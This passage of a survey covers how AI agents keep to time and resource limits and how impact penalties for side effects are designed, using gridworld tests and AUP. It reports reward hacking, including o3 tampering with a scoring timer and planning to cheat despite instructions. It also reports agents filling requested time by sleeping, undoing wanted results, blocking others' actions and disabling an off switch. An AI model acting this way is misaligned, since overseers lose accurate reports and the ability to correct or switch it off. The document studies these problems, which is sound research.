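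Limits on resource use have similar gaps. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, once ran with a limit on each program's processor time, which the researchers set to avoid runaway computation. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. These programs stayed within the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. The limit did not cover elapsed time or require a result.

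A program that Tom Murphy VII wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo games did something similar in Tetris. Just before it would have lost, it paused the game and left it paused. Its objective depended on values in the game's memory, which could not get worse while the game was paused. Any wall-clock measure would have shown that it had stopped playing.

The sleeping programs and the paused game exploited what the clock didn't count, without tampering with the clock. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a language model that interfered with the clock itself. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write code that ran fast. The model's code looked up an answer that the scoring system had already calculated and prevented that system from measuring the real running time, so the code appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

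Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. These results are from a 2025 model on tasks that let it see or reach the scoring code. A timer outside the agent's control would prevent this kind of tampering, but it would not have stopped GenProg's programs from sleeping.

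### Whether a slower system is safer

Arguments for slowing AI down usually assume that people will have more time to notice a problem and step in. One proposal, known as "slow substrates", is to run an advanced system on slower hardware. The quality of its thinking would stay the same, but weaker but faster supervisors could keep up with it.

An early experiment tested part of this idea using StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides act at once and play continues while they decide what to do. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, played a text version against the game's weakest built-in opponent. The model normally took about six seconds to respond, and the experimenter added more delay.

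| Added delay, as a share of normal response time | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 9 |
| 300% | 7 |
| 400% | 2 |
| 500% | 0 |

In one of the lost games, the model correctly identified that it was under attack and needed new units, but it could not act in time. The results show that enough delay can cancel out an advantage in reasoning, at least in ten games per setting with one model. They are weaker evidence about safety, because delay hurts a StarCraft player only while an opponent keeps moving. An agent managing an inbox has no opponent, so if it decides to delete the lease, the lease is deleted whether the decision takes six seconds or 40.

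One critic objected that the slowed model was playing worse than it could. It had never trained at such speeds, and a player who expected to be slow would rely on automatic defences and long-term strategy instead of quick reactions. A tester who judged the slowed model by its losses would underestimate it and might wrongly conclude that it was safe. The experimenter replied that future models might detect that they were too slow and adjust their strategy without further training. Such models would make better test subjects, but slowing them down would offer less protection.

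*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence that slowness can hide ability. It tested current models on 50 games and web tasks in which the situation keeps changing, and timed them in three ways. In the first, the world kept moving while the model was thinking. In the second, the world paused until the model acted. In the third, one simulated second passed for every 64 tokens the model generated, regardless of hardware speed.

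With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the world paused and 14% in real time. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. On the token clock, Opus completed 30% and Gemini 34%. Some of the loss in real time therefore came from slow hardware and connections, which a company could improve without changing the model. A safety test that recorded only Opus's 14% would miss most of what it could do on faster hardware, or in any setting where nothing else moves.

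How much speed matters also depends on the task. People completed 72% of the games, while the best agent completed 31.7%. People acted about every 0.9 seconds, and the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, where understanding the instructions mattered more, GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% and people completed 7.3%.

Slowing a system down protects against harm that depends on quick reactions, or that builds up through many small actions while someone is watching. It does little against a single bad action, or one that looks harmless to a reviewer.

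### Whether language-model agents can keep time

An owner who writes "spend an hour on this" relies on the agent to tell when an hour has passed. A language model has no internal clock, so it can only work out the time from the text in its context or from a tool that reports it.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too high, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too high. Both tended to give the time a person would need, such as a minute for a task that took the model a few seconds. The other two, both small open models, typically gave estimates that were too low and had no clear relation to the actual times. On longer tasks with tools, estimates made beforehand were off by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-4o's estimates afterwards were also wrong, at 30 seconds for tasks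 that had taken 10 minutes.

Agents can also overlook the time that passes between messages. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built conversations in which the user returns after a gap, and asked people whether the agent should look the information up again or rely on what it found earlier. Looking it up again makes sense for a stock price, which goes out of date in seconds, but not for the radius of the Earth. Even when every message carried a timestamp, no model scored above 65% for agreement with people's judgements, where guessing would score 50%.

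More recent agents often check the date when they need it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), four systems with visible reasoning resumed a conversation after a break. They consulted a clock in 93.5% of responses when the user's message left out the date, and in 17.9% when it included the date. A fifth system consulted the clock in only one of 42 responses to messages without a date.

A deadline is harder, because the agent has to keep track of the time while doing something else. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate the terms of a job within four to six minutes, counting each message as taking as long as a person would need to say it. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message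 also included the time remaining.

The same agents almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, succeeding 99% of the time with only five turns. The timed negotiations lasted about seven turns on average, so the agents had enough turns to agree but did not do so before time ran out. These agents followed limits stated in turns much more reliably than limits stated in minutes.

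#### Working for as long as the user asked

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most direct test of a pace instruction. The researchers added an instruction to work for a full period to 222 tasks, mostly in coding, computer use and research. Each task had three versions with different durations, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours across all tasks. The agents could check a clock, and the researchers timed each run from outside, where the agent couldn't alter the record.

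| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | How much longer it worked when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever length of time the user had asked for. It overran short requests and stopped early on long ones. In one run with a 75-second request, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, started timing itself from that point and answered after 15 minutes. It followed the requests more closely on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve.

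GPT-6 Astra's timing was much better, but it was not always working for the whole of the requested time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of its on-time runs on tasks other than question answering. Near the end, it was still making progress in 11 runs, rechecking earlier work in 24, and sleeping after apparently finishing in 14. The rechecking may have been useful. The last 14 runs met the requested time by sleeping, which is also how GenProg's programs met their processor limit.

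It isn't obvious what else those agents should have done. If the task was finished, continuing to change things could have made the result worse, and a user who wanted a low-impact agent might prefer it to sleep. Allowing more time seldom helped, as Astra's score improved on only 23% of tasks between the shortest and longest requests. An agent that reported it had finished early would have served most users better than one that waited silently.

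Each agent attempted each version once, and the instruction had only one wording, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other requests. The surrounding software matters too. On a smaller set of tasks, Astra was on time in 61% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program and 27% in Anthropic's Claude Code, although a change of provider may have caused part of that drop.

#### Keeping to a budget

Garikaparthi's larger models overestimated how long they would take, but the five models that Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* usually underestimated how many tokens or other resources they would need. The researchers recorded each model attempting a task without a limit, then replayed the attempt and asked the model at every turn how much more it would need. The model could also answer that the task was impossible.

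On attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They generally predicted failure only in the last fifth. Stopping as soon as a model labelled a task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model's answer can therefore be a useful signal to stop, even if its estimate of how much more budget it needs is poor.

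Developers can also keep count for the agent. Before each new step, the tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows an agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain. Sehgal and colleagues' updates did the same for time, measured in seconds.

A stricter option is to enforce the limit from outside the agent. In *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, the surrounding software stops the agent after 4, 10 or 20 minutes. If the agent overruns, the attempt counts as a timeout even if it has left a finished answer. An outside timer can enforce a maximum without the agent's help. It can also enforce a minimum by holding the answer back until the minimum time has passed, but it can't make the agent spend that time on the task.

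## Choosing the baseline for measuring impact

A clock can measure how long an agent took, but measuring its impact requires comparing two states of the world. Suppose the inbox owner's assistant files 300 old messages between Monday and Friday, while 400 new ones arrive. Friday's inbox then differs from Monday's by 700 messages, but by only 300 from what it would have been on Friday without the assistant.

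The *baseline* is the state that a designer compares with the result of an agent's actions. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened, so an agent needs a "default world" to judge its own impact. Definitions of harm often use a baseline too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a definition in which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and measures the harm against a default decision.

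### Three worlds to compare with

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty of β × d(sₜ; s′ₜ) from the task reward at every step, where sₜ is the state after t steps, s′ₜ is the baseline state at the same step, d measures the difference between them and β is the penalty weight. They compare three baselines.

| Baseline | s′ₜ | In the inbox on Friday |
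|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | Monday's inbox |
| Inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | Friday's inbox if the assistant had done nothing all week |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | Friday's inbox if the assistant had skipped only its last action |

Stepwise inaction starts afresh at each step and asks what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

Both inaction baselines need a *null action*, the action that counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein had imagined a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. These can lead to different outcomes because an agent may affect its surroundings just by being there, as Lindner and colleagues note. If the owner stops sorting her own mail because she has an assistant, her inbox will be messier with an idle assistant than with none.

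### A vase and a dish of sushi on the same belt

In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the test lasts 20 steps. To see what each baseline rewards, suppose the vase would break at step 4 and the agent can lift it off at step 2. Suppose also that the agent loses 2 points at every step when the vase's condition, whole or broken, differs from the baseline.

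Under the starting-state baseline, the agent lifts the vase off the belt, leaves it off and keeps all 50 points, because the vase was whole at the start. This baseline causes a problem when the belt carries something the agent has no reason to touch. In a second test, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent earns points only for reaching a goal square elsewhere. If the customer eats the sushi at step 4 and the test again lasts 20 steps, the world differs from s₀ for 17 steps, and the agent would lose 34 points. It can avoid this loss by taking the dish off the belt. Preventing changes that others make because those changes would raise the measured impact is called *interference*.

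The inaction baseline removes the reason to take the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But it also penalises the agent for saving the vase, which would have broken at step 4 if the agent had done nothing. An agent that saves the vase and leaves it whole loses 2 points a step from step 4 onwards and finishes with 16. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt at step 3, the vase breaks at step 5 and the agent finishes with 48. Undoing the wanted results of a task to bring the measured impact back down is called *offsetting*.

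Under stepwise inaction, a whole vase becomes the default once the agent has lifted it off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The customer also gets the sushi. However, the agent loses nothing by putting the vase back, because the vase is still whole when it returns to the belt, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing.

To catch such delayed effects, the agent has to predict and compare what will follow from each action and from its null action. If it loses 2 points whenever an action changes whether the vase eventually breaks, it has 48 points after saving the vase and would have 46 after putting it back, so it doesn't put it back.

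### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues ran both tests with an agent that learned by trial and error in a small grid. They combined each baseline with several measures of difference, based on which states the agent could still reach or which rewards it could still earn. For each combination, they used the penalty weight that worked best.

| Baseline | Left the sushi alone | Left the vase safe |
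|---|---|---|
| Starting state | With 1 of 3 types of measure | With all 8 variants |
| Inaction | With all 3 types | With 2 of 8 variants, and sometimes with a third |
| Stepwise inaction | With all 3 types | With all 8 variants |

The one success with the sushi under the starting-state baseline is misleading. The measure recorded only how easily the agent could restore the exact starting state, which was impossible whether or not it took the dish, so the penalty never varied. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the grid. The two clear successes with the vase under the inaction baseline came from measures that ignored reversible changes. Lifting the vase off the belt therefore carried no penalty, and the agent had nothing to offset.

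An agent with no penalty also did well, scoring 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, where a score of 1 meant the desired behaviour. The two tests can therefore show that a baseline creates a bad incentive, but not that a penalty makes an agent safer. The researchers also supplied a perfect model of what the null action would lead to, which an agent outside a simulation would not have.

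In the first version of the vase test, the agent repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt, collecting the reward each time. According to Krakovna on AXRP, the fix was to arrange the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

The starting-state baseline did better on a test in which the agent could disable its own off switch. Three of the eight penalties that used the inaction baseline led the agent to disable the switch, while none that used the starting-state baseline did. Krakovna and colleagues could not run their version of stepwise inaction on this test.

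### When doing nothing causes a crash

Stepwise inaction works badly if the null action is itself dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would therefore get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. And if the measure counts every difference from the baseline, the agent gets a large penalty just for keeping the car on the road.

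The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving in s₀. Following the road would be a better default, but it is useless for an agent that sorts mail. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy for each task, though this would take time and not always be possible.

It is also unclear what doing nothing, the "null action", means for a software agent. Naiff and Goel suggest it could mean returning an empty string. But if the agent's job is to pay an invoice due today, returning an empty string results in a late payment. Whoever chooses the null action may also have an interest in the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way of pricing the risk of agents' actions, fixes the null action by contract.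 Otherwise, an operator who had seen the price could pick whichever null action made the agent's effect look smallest.

Another possible baseline is an agent that hands every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes this idea to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, who proposed it as a standard for performance, not impact. With this baseline, the car's impact would be measured against whatever the human driver would have done instead of against the crash.

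### Why an agent should close the door

Predicting what follows from an action can miss delayed effects. In the usual method, an *inaction rollout*, the agent predicts what would happen if it took its next action and then did nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent considering a jump cannot include its landing in the prediction. The jump may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

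Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an example in which the rollout fails in the other direction. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door. Under the rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once outside, it can walk away without a further penalty, because the vase would also break if the agent did nothing. Closing the door might even add a penalty, because that would change the default outcome.

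The inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a house whose door never opened, so the agent has a reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting too, using the term broadly for undoing any of one's own effects. They distinguish effects that are part of the task's goal from effects of the steps along the way. The agent should keep the vase off the belt, because saving it was the goal, but it should close the door, because opening it was only a way to get to the shop. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both kinds of effect, and the stepwise inaction baseline encourages it to undo neither.

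Krakovna said on AXRP that she once thought stepwise inaction was clearly better, but examples like the door had changed her mind. Some researchers still prefer it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it penalises each action only once and never penalises the agent for doing nothing.

Changing the task reward can save the vase while keeping the inaction baseline. If the agent earns 3 points for every step that the vase is whole, instead of 50 for lifting it, keeping it whole is still worth 1 point a step after the penalty of 2. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to accept other damage. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. And an agent that keeps earning after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

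The reward would also have to cover the good consequences of finishing the task, which can be impossible to list. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of a cure for cancer, after which people live longer and do many different things. The agent should leave those effects in place, whereas an agent that builds a power plant should clean up the pollution. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline once the task is complete, but called the idea "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

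Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent compares its plan with inaction over a limited period. It would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse something it did years ago, which other people may have relied on since. The penalty would not cover any harm that appeared after the period ended.

### Preserving the ability to do later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place later. For example, nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. Their method gives the agent a bonus for how well it could carry out a range of possible later tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. A task that would take n steps adds an amount proportional to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. On its own, this bonus encourages interference. For example, it encourages the agent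 to stop a customer from eating sushi, because eating it makes every later task involving it impossible.

To prevent this, the researchers add a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They compare the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that has followed this policy from the start for the same number of steps. Both then attempt the later task, and the agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal. The credit is the discount factor raised to the number of steps taken by the slower of the two. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reference agent that needs five steps, the credit is 0.59 whether the agent needs three steps or five, and 0.48 if it needs seven. If the customer would have eaten the sushi under the baseline policy, the agent gets no credit for later tasks involving it, so it has no reason to stop the customer from eating it.

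Formally, the bonus creates an incentive to interfere if an agent that received only the bonus, and no reward for its task, could earn more from the starting state with some other policy than with the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a *deterministic* world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The credit for a later task can never exceed γ to the power n′, because the larger of n and n′ is never smaller than n′. An agent that follows the baseline policy earns exactly that amount, because it is always in the same state as the reference agent.

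The proof has conditions:

- Someone has to supply the baseline policy, and the comparison has to run it from the start of the task.
- The proof does not show that the default is safe. A reference driver who lets go of the wheel still crashes.
- It covers only the bonus, so a badly written task reward could still encourage the agent to interfere or to put the vase back.

The result does not extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will knock over a vase, and consider a later task that needs the vase, ignoring discounting. If chance plays out separately for the agent and the reference agent, and the agent does nothing, the probability that both vases stay whole is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The agent can raise this to 0.9 by guarding its own vase, so it has a reason to get in the visitor's way. If both agents faced the same chance events, guarding would gain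 nothing, because the reference agent would lose its vase whenever the guarding mattered. Krakovna and colleagues propose this solution, but they don't know how to replay the same random events outside a simulation.

In their sushi test, an agent with the bonus but no baseline policy interfered once per episode on average, and an agent with both never did. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the baseline policy reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The baseline policy made no difference to side effects in the other tests. The exact version of the method avoided all of those side effects, but it ran out of memory on the largest test, which had only three boxes and three coins.

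### An agent that holds the world still

The same incentive that leads an agent to take away a customer's sushi could lead a very capable agent to prevent almost any change. Every meal, conversation and birth moves the world further from the starting state s₀, so an agent with a starting-state baseline could reduce its penalty by stopping them all. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, warns that rewarding an agent for keeping the starting state reachable encourages it to prevent every irreversible event, including people eating. Naiff and Goel reject the starting-state baseline because of this incentive towards stagnation.

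Raising the penalty weight would make the problem worse under a starting-state baseline. If other people make 1,000 changes a day, the agent is penalised for all of them even when it does nothing, and a higher weight increases that penalty. Designers usually expect a high weight to produce a timid agent that at worst does nothing, and one reply to Armstrong's 2012 post was that the machine can always do nothing. That is reassuring only if doing nothing carries no penalty. Doing nothing never carries a penalty under stepwise inaction, and it carries none under the inaction baseline as long as the agent has not yet acted.

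The inaction baseline would not encourage an agent to freeze the world, because the baseline itself keeps changing. But it could encourage the agent to force events back to the course they would have taken if it had not acted, which was the worry in the 2012 objection about nanotechnology. People respond to the agent's actions, and their responses also count as differences from the baseline. An agent that had cured a disease could reduce its penalty by undoing whatever the survivors went on to do.

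Chaotic systems such as the weather add to the difficulty. Lindner and colleagues expect that where every small action has large effects, an impact penalty will either stop the agent from acting at all or, if its weight is low enough to let the agent act, be too small to prevent real harm.

Stepwise inaction treats each new state as the default, so it gives an agent no lasting reason to freeze the world or force it back to an earlier state. But it also gives the agent no reason to end a freeze already in place. If an agent locks every file in an office, a penalty based on a rollout can apply to the locking, but keeping the files locked the next day adds no penalty.

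The only experimental evidence for this worry comes from a small gridworld involving a dish of sushi, and even there the result depended on which measure was used. It may still be serious because the starting-state penalty doesn't distinguish the agent's changes from anyone else's, so the agent's incentive to prevent changes grows with its ability to prevent them.

A written instruction can leave out the same distinction. If an office manager tells her agent to keep the handbook as it is except for the phone number, the agent might restore a paragraph that a colleague rewrote that afternoon. Telling it to edit only the phone number would leave the colleague's paragraph in place.

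## Measuring how much an agent has changed

After choosing a baseline, the designer still needs a way to calculate how much the actual state differs from it. A formula for this is called an *impact measure*. Suppose the inbox assistant archives 300 newsletters and deletes one lease. A measure that counts changed messages would give the newsletters 300 times the weight of the lease, but the owner would probably give the lease more weight. Some proposed measures compare descriptions of the world, and others compare what the agent could still achieve from each state.

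### Billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein write X for the event that an AI switches on, and ¬X for the event that it stays off. They want the world given X to resemble the world given ¬X. As Armstrong had suggested in 2012, they compare the two using a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this "twenty billion questions". Two worlds with the same answers to every question count as the same world. If V is a complete list of answers, the penalty is

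R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

with the maximum taken over all possible lists. The AI estimates how probable each list is with itself switched on and with itself off, and R is the largest gap.

The reasoning is that an AI can hardly gain great power without disturbing some of these variables, and each added variable gives it one more thing to hold steady. An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable as it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that control. The variables don't need careful definitions. The stock exchange figure, for example, could be the output of a particular wire, even though the wire would carry something else in a world without an exchange. Designers have to leave out anything tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, but they could include the whole county's.

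The formula is much better at detecting an AI that forces the world into one narrow outcome than one that spreads its effects over many outcomes. Suppose that a million lists are equally likely without the AI, and that the AI replaces them all with a million different ones, also equally likely. None of the original lists is still possible, but R is only 0.000001 because no list has a probability above one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula, and adding up all the gaps in probability and halving the total would give 1 in this case.

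Naiff and Goel's version of the idea compares the variables one at a time and takes the expected size of the largest difference. It detects the scrambled future, but it needs a common scale, because someone has to decide how many points on the Shanghai index equal one unit of air pressure. Naiff and Goel also describe a 2022 proposal by Griffin and colleagues that penalises the agent at each step for the change in its distance from the baseline. The penalty is γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ, where dₜ is the distance at step t and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode the terms cancel, leaving only the discounted distance at the end, so an agent could make a mess while it works as long as it cleans up. With an inaction baseline, the agent therefore has a reason to close the front door, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

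### Whether the AI's existence matters or shows

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures asks how much it would matter to know that the AI was on. They take a large set U of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds by some standard, and a large set F of facts about the world. The penalty is

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where u′ is any utility function in U, S is any collection of facts from F, and E is the expected score. Suppose one function in U scores worlds by the number of whales. Learning that a spam filter was running should not change the expected number of whales, and if it does, the filter has done more than filter spam. Because the formula takes the maximum, a single sensitive function is enough to raise the penalty. The set has to leave out functions that care directly about whether the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI,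 or another superintelligence, could choose a set likely to include everything people care about, with others added in case of gaps.

Their third idea is that an AI has low impact if nobody can later tell whether it existed. They imagine an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no record. If we can't tell from today's evidence whether this person lived, we can no longer distinguish the person's effects from everything else that happened. For an AI, the test might use the state of the world 50 years later. An ideal observer with all the data might always find some trace, so they instead measure what share of the data, chosen at random, the observer would need to reach ten-to-one odds that the AI had existed.

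As written, that share rises as the impact falls, because a fainter trace takes more data to find. So a designer would have to invert it before subtracting it as a penalty. The example also has a moral gap, because the forgotten Londoner had a whole life, and killing such a person in 1850 might be just as undetectable today.

### States that the agent can no longer reach

Lindner and colleagues describe these proposals as abstract and credit *relative reachability*, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, with being concrete. The reachability of state y from state x is

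Reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over its possible policies. Without discounting, γ is 1 and reachability becomes the best chance the agent has of getting to y at all.

The simplest measure built on this, *unreachability*, is 1 − Reach(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, such as breaking a vase, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the rest.

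Relative reachability looks at every state x instead of only the baseline, and averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = average over x of max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

In a world with four states, a robot is on the left or right side of a room and a vase is whole or broken. The robot can cross the room and break the vase from either side, but can't mend it. In the baseline, the robot is on the left and the vase is whole. Without discounting, breaking the vase has the following effect.

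| State | Reachable from the baseline | Reachable after breaking the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so it scores 0.5 on relative reachability. Crossing the room scores 0 because the robot can walk back. With a discount factor of 0.9, breaking the vase scores 0.475, and crossing the room scores 0.0475 because some states are now a step further away.

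This measure is more sensitive than unreachability, but it doesn't weight vases equally. In a room with ten vases, breaking any one makes half of the states unreachable and scores 0.5. Breaking all ten scores 0.999, so the first vase broken adds about as much to the score as the other nine together.

Counting states can also give different results from measuring *empowerment*, which is an agent's control over its surroundings, based on how much information its actions carry about the future state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent's empowerment might not change if it destroyed a vase and put a dish of sushi in its place. Relative reachability would still count the loss, because gaining new states doesn't compensate for losing old ones.

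### Goals that the agent can no longer pursue

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli replaced states with goals in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The *attainable utility* of a goal is the most reward an agent could collect if it pursued that goal from now on. Averaged over a set of goals r, the measure is

d(s; s′) = average over r of |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

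where Vᵣ(s) is the attainable utility of goal r from state s.

Suppose the two goals in the four-state world are "be on the right" and "vase whole", and each has a value of 1 if the robot can achieve it and 0 if it can't. Breaking the vase leaves the first goal's value at 1 and lowers the second's from 1 to 0. The average change is 0.5, the same as for relative reachability. The two measures would also agree in this world with one goal for each possible state.

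The score depends on which goals the designer includes. Adding "vase broken", which the robot can achieve in either case, lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.33. Replacing "vase whole" with "be on the left" lowers it to 0.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) turns the measure into a penalty on actions. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

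where ∅ is the null action, λ is the penalty weight, and Qᵢ is the most that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i after taking the given action. The baseline here is stepwise inaction.

The case for AUP assumes that the designer will get the reward wrong and later correct it. Turner argues in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the correction is futile if the agent has already made the correct goal unattainable. Since nobody can write that goal down, the hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the correct one too.

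### When gaining an ability counts as impact

Suppose the robot is on the left and a door in the middle of the room is about to lock for good, but the robot can wedge it open. If it does nothing, it can never reach the right side, so the goal "be on the right" has a value of 0. If it wedges the door, that value is 1. The value of "vase whole" is 1 in both cases, so the attainable utility measure is 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase. Relative reachability is 0 because the robot loses no options by wedging the door, since it could still take the wedge out and let the door lock.

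This happens only if the door is closing. If the door stayed open, a robot that did nothing now could still walk through later, so without discounting, it would gain nothing from the wedge.

The original AUP paper also considered dividing the total change by the total utility the agent could attain after doing nothing. The vase would still score 0.5. But if the agent does nothing about the door, only one of the two goals is attainable, so wedging it would score 1.

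A penalty on gains in ability seems reasonable when the gain is in power, even if it seems perverse for harmless wedges. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent that has to keep its attainable utilities steady has an incentive not to amass power or improve itself. The off-switch test by Krakovna and colleagues supports this. The three penalties that led the agent to disable the switch were all versions of relative reachability or attainable utility that counted only losses. Disabling the switch keeps options open for the agent, so there was presumably no loss to penalize.

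Krakovna and colleagues treat whether to count gains as a separate design choice. Both measures belong to a family that they call *value-difference measures*, which take a weighted sum of f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)) over sources of value x. A designer can choose states or goals as the sources, and then an f that counts only decreases or every change. If f counts every change, the penalty also discourages improvements that people would want.

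### Pushing a box into a corner

An agent without a penalty had done well in the sushi and vase tests, but it scored 0 in another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests. In that test, an agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal, lost a point for every move, and had to push a box out of the way. Taking the shortest path meant pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck. On a slightly longer path, the agent could push the box to the right and still be able to move it back.

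With relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent took the longer path under all three baselines and scored close to 1. With unreachability, it scored 0 under all three. Even after the safer push, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Unreachability therefore gave both paths the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. The scores are averages over 20 runs. They again use the best penalty weight for each measure, so they show what each measure can achieve when someone already knows the desired behaviour and can tune the weight to produce it.

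Turner's thesis reports that AUP also compared well with a method that preserves reachability on a range of small gridworlds, even when AUP's auxiliary goals were randomly generated. But these worlds have only dozens of states. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states.

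### SafeLife and the single random goal

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in worlds with billions of states, using SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid, creating or destroying cells, and can disturb a moving pattern just by coming near it. The agent earned its reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones, and the reward did not depend on what happened to the green patterns also living on the grid.

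The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent. A perfect score was 0, and each disturbed pattern typically added about 4. The agent did not receive this score.

Earlier AUP agents preserved their ability to achieve many random goals. Learning the value of even one goal takes a lot of training in a world this large, so this version used a single auxiliary goal generated by a neural network. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. The network learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from different situations. It then trained on the real task, with a penalty for changing how much of the reward it could collect.

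| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

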